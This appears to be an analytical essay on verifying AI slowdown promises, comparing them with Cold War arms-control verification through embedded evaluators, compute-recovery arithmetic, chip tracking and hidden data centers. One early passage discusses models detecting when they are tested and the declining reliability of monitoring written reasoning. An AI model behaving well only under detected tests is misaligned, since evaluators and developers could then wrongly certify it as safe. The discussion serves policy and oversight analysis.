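Putting independent people inside a company is the most direct way to check its claims. Amodei promised to admit evaluators to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic planned to choose them from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

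Such evaluators could examine models the public cannot use. According to Faisal, this is why Kaplan wanted auditors inside companies to verify the companies' capability measurements. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can set the terms. ABC News reported that in November Amodei suggested legislation should cover embedded evaluators, along with mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license.

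Such access allowed METR's researchers to review Anthropic's internal data, interview its staff, and estimate that the company was speeding up. No outsider could have learned this from satellite images or public models. Anthropic did not announce its delay until the end of November, so the estimate is not proof of a broken promise, but it would give METR a baseline for judging whether the delay made any difference.

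The arrangements also have gaps. An evaluator can report only on the systems it sees, and a small team cannot follow everything that thousands of chips and agents are doing. If a company limits the scope of an assessment, the report may be accurate but leave out the rest of its work. A government would probably resist giving a foreign rival's inspectors anything like an employee's access.

Evaluators may also misjudge a model that the company lets them test. In the passage that Davidmanheim quoted, Pachocki expected future models to detect more often when someone is testing or training them. If a model detects a test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it would act in real use, even though detecting the test might not change its behavior.

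Evaluators have often tried to deal with this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki expected the main current ways of checking whether models behave as intended to become less reliable. He said developers might, for example, have to develop a successor to monitoring written reasoning before they cross a shared limit. METR has separately reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

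Models that can detect tests would be a problem for these limits even if every company were honest. Developers would agree to stop at a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. If a model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test, a company could sincerely but wrongly report that it had met this condition, and its evaluators could make the same mistake.

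## Which methods of 1987–1991 would work for AI?

Suppose a rival government announces that its AI companies will halve the computing they use for their largest training runs. The largest so far took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the new limit is 10²⁶. No treaty requires this, and the government invites no inspectors. Analysts would have much the same job as the American agencies had in December 1988. They would have to work out whether the rival was keeping its promise, whether keeping it made much difference, and what the rival wanted.

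### Turning the promise into a checklist

Gorbachev gave a figure for tanks but did not specify how divisions would be structured, and Yazov used that gap to keep his infantry regiments. The rival's announcement has similar gaps, such as not defining a training run. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were probably continuing to pretrain existing models instead of always starting from scratch. A company that did this could stop at 10²⁶ operations, call the next stage a new run, and still get the model it wanted.

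Before any evidence arrives, analysts should write down what would break the promise and what would weaken it without breaking its wording:

| Part of the promise | Would break it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a run | One run of more than 10²⁶ operations | Several smaller runs that build on the same model |
| Kind of training | A larger pretraining run under another name | Much more reinforcement learning on a smaller model |
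| Companies covered | A covered company exceeds the limit | A company outside the promise trains the larger model |
| Chips no longer needed for large runs | Nothing, since the promise does not mention them | The chips go to research on better algorithms |

A list like this makes it harder to move the threshold later. In July 1988 some House witnesses would have accepted the withdrawal of two armies as sufficient evidence, but no withdrawal could have convinced others.

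Analysts also need a rule for small evasions. Yazov hid the exchange of regiments, but the tanks still left, so an analyst who took one misleading statement as proof of bad faith would have been wrong about the withdrawal. One useful test is how senior the people behind an evasion must have been. A project manager might split one run into two to save it, but hiding 100,000 chips would take money and permission from the top, so a secret site of that size would be much stronger evidence against the government.

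### Motives and dissents

Analysts should keep their view of the rival's motives out of the count. The same halving could have several causes, and each gives them something different to look for:

| Possible motive | What analysts should expect |
|---|---|
| The rival is short of chips | Runs grow again when new chips arrive |
| Better algorithms have made huge runs unnecessary | Its models keep improving at the usual pace |
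| It fears losing control of AI | It also restricts its own AI agents and tightens security |
| It wants competitors to slow down | It presses them to match the cut but leaves its own research alone |

Self-interest can make restraint more believable. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that slowing down may set the United States back little or not at all, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A government that accepted this argument might limit its companies without caring about anyone else's safety. Analysts could then expect it to keep a promise of restraint without learning much about its goodwill, as they could with the Soviet Union in 1988 because of its economy.

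They would also disagree, and a recent dispute about Anthropic is a good model for recording dissent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80 percent of the company's speedup in AI research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put the share below 50 percent. He reasoned that once AI had made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing power caused much of the speedup.

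Readers can see which assumption divides the two estimates and why it matters. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research computing would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests. The DIA director's dissent of February 1989 was useful because it also let readers see which assumption was in dispute and why it mattered.

Better access does not remove the need for dissent. METR had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders would have to a foreign rival, yet it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew where they had to trust it.

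### From warning time to recovery time

NATO measured its safety partly by how many days of warning it would have before a Soviet attack. For AI, the closest equivalent is the time a rival would need to regain the capability it gave up. A rival that had promised to limit its computing power could do this without breaking the promise, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less.

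Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, then compared the scores with the computing that developers had used for training. The computing needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. At a steady rate of improvement, the rival would regain its old capability after

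*t* = ln *c* / ln *g* years,

where *c* is the factor by which it cut its computing and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. For a halving, *t* = ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years, or just under five months. For a tenfold cut, *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about fifteen months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on how much capability rises with extra computing, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Their full range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold a year:

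| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Recovery from a halving | Recovery from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range | Never | Never |
| 4 times | Llama 2 models | 6 months | 20 months |
| 6 times | Central estimate | Under 5 months | 15 months |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 models | 3 months | 9 months |
| 50 times | Top of the range | 2 months | 7 months |

The calculation assumes that better algorithms raise efficiency equally at every scale, but a rival that stops enlarging its runs may gain less from them. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company's algorithms seem to become three times as efficient in a year when tested on its new, larger model, but only 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the old scale. Recovery from a halving would then take about nine months instead of seven and a half. He suspects the correction is small given how companies actually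 measure progress.

The formula also assumes that the cut does not slow research, which needs computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If the rival halved its research computing too, progress would run at 2⁻⁰·⁴⁵, or 73 percent, of its former rate. Applying this to the sixfold estimate gives:

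| What the rival cuts | Recovery from a halving | Recovery from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest training runs only | Under 5 months | 15 months |
| Research computing as well | 6 months | 3.6 years |
| Research computing and research labor as well | 9 months | 13 years |

The last row describes a company whose researchers are all AI agents running on the same chips, so cutting its computing also cuts its labor. Nobody has tested the model on cuts as large as tenfold, so the 13-year figure is only an illustration. The comparison between rows is still useful because it shows that a promise covering only the largest runs leaves research untouched, and may even speed it up if researchers get the spare chips. Analysts should therefore care more about the rival's research computing than about the limit it chose to announce.

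A limit also sets a rival back further the longer it lasts. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, of which better algorithms alone could supply about 0.3. Halving the size of a run lowers the score by about 0.12 points. A rival that stayed at the halved level would regain its old capability well within two years. But if everyone else followed the trend, it would be about two and a half months behind them at first, eight months behind after a year and fourteen months behind after two.

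These gaps are large compared with the leads that countries are trying to protect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the same rough arithmetic, a country with that lead would lose it after about 8 to 21 months at the halved level, if its competitors kept to the trend.

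Recovery time is still a poorer safeguard than warning time. NATO could expect to notice a Soviet call-up, but a researcher who finds a better algorithm gives no such signal. The rival could also drop its limit and train on the chips it already had. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in about two months, sooner than better algorithms would make up for the cut.

### Where the comparison with tanks fails

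A destroyed tank is slow to replace, but a trained model is stored as files of weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with access can copy those files. A company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Its researchers would also still know the algorithms.

A rival can acquire capability it did not build through theft as well as distillation. Parrack warns that China or another state could steal the weights of American models or copy secret algorithms, and so erase much or all of the American lead almost overnight.

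Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would slow down along with the American ones they copy. The Soviet army did not depend on American forces in this way, so disbanding an American tank division would not have reduced the number of Soviet tanks. If the paper is right, the American lead would shrink more slowly than in the calculation above.

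Errors in counting matter more for chips than for tanks. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and analysts could probably trace all but roughly a million, or 5 percent of the total. A 5 percent error in the count of Soviet tanks west of the Urals would not have hidden an army able to conquer Western Europe, but a million untraced chips could include enough for several runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, because each run needs only about 100,000 H100s for a month.

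Small sites are also easy to miss. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, the size of a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. A cheat can compensate for a small site by running it longer. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about ten months.

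### Does AI have a bridging unit?

Bridging units were useful to watch because an attacker needed them near the border much more than a defender did. An equivalent for AI would be something that a developer racing ahead needs, that a developer keeping its promise can do without, and that outsiders can count. There are several candidates, all of them weak:

| Candidate | Why watch it | Why it is weak evidence |
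|---|---|---|
| Huge clusters with fast links between chips | The largest training runs use them | They also serve customers, and training methods that tolerate slower links are improving |
| AI agents doing AI research | A company that only sells existing models needs few of them | The same agents write ordinary software, and outsiders cannot see their work |
| Unreleased models | A company may use its best model to build the next one | A careful company also holds models back for testing |
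| Accounts that send a competitor's model huge numbers of questions | A company that distills needs the answers | Ordinary businesses send many questions too, and only the competitor sees the accounts |
| Undeclared data centers | An honest rival has less reason to hide chips | Armed forces keep sites secret for other reasons |

The fast links are the most like a bridge, since they are physical equipment that a very large training run needs. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, five of which would restrict these links. Before such a restriction, a company could have good commercial reasons to build a cluster with fast links, so finding one would be weak evidence of what the company planned to train.

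Capability research looks more promising because its purpose is to make models stronger, but it is hard to separate from other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, wanted a definition that would still work if companies relabeled their projects. They rejected the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because it would leave companies no room for safety research. They proposed a narrower one that errs toward counting harmless work as capability research. An auditor could apply it with access to the company's logs, but not from satellite images alone.

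An undeclared data center would be the strongest evidence against the rival, but only if the rival had agreed to declare all its data centers. In the invented case it has declared nothing, so an unlisted site would break no promise. Negotiators can partly supply this missing indicator by requiring declarations, because a secret site would then be a violation whatever the rival was doing there.

Offensive and defensive capabilities are harder to tell apart in AI, partly because there is no border to cross. Soviet bridging equipment was useful for attack because the rivers lay to the west. A model that gets better at finding software flaws can help people repair or exploit them, and its developer needs the same chips and researchers either way.

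### Could verified limits on hardware be enough?

Some specialists think inspectors could make a rival's motives matter much less. If inspectors controlled every chip that could be used for a forbidden training run, a hostile government would be no more able to carry one out than a friendly one. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the task into three parts: preventing known chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips don't go uninspected, and finding chips that are already hidden.

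The paper treats the first two as manageable. Inspectors could watch each known site and, as a last resort, shut off its power. They could follow new chips from the factory, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-speed memory these processors need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If no new chips escaped, inspectors would have to find only the hidden stock that existed when the agreement began.

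Larsen and Dean make a similar case for companies. They think audited records of computing would let competitors and the public trust a company that said it was slowing down. They don't claim their proposal would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the extra year to reach a more lasting agreement.

Hidden stocks of chips are the weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined effort could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. It also acknowledges that it leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and respond to a violation.

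How serious this is depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods had cut the requirement to about 10²⁶. A rival would struggle to hide a cluster that could do that many in a month. If methods became six times more efficient each year, however, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ operations in about fifteen months. A site with 10,000 H100s could then train the model in a month, and satellite analysts start missing sites at about that size.

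Others doubt that any government should rely on a rival's restraint for its security. In November, Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supported coordination with China and welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but he wanted the United States to keep its export controls on chips. The controls would leave China with less computing power if it broke an agreement, so the United States would depend less on judging China's intentions correctly.

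Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, relies on incentives instead. He expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal. This still requires judging what Beijing wants, but that is simpler than judging whether its leaders are sincere. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rely on a deal between the two presidents, but not to rule one out.

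The doubters disagree about whether a country can slow down alone. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown does not work. Parrack thinks the United States could slow down alone because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could give up some of that speed without knowing China's intentions, much as NATO could cut readiness once it had several more weeks of warning. But his argument depends on export controls holding and on better protection against theft.

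The supporters of hardware limits have the better case as long as a dangerous model needs a very large cluster of chips. Inspectors could then verify limits on computing hardware roughly as they did for tanks under the 1990 treaty, and misjudging a rival's motives would do less harm. If a few thousand chips become enough, the problem will be more like the Soviet biological weapons program, which Western agencies failed to measure until a scientist defected. Hardware limits would still make cheating harder, but governments would again have to judge whether the rival meant to keep its word.
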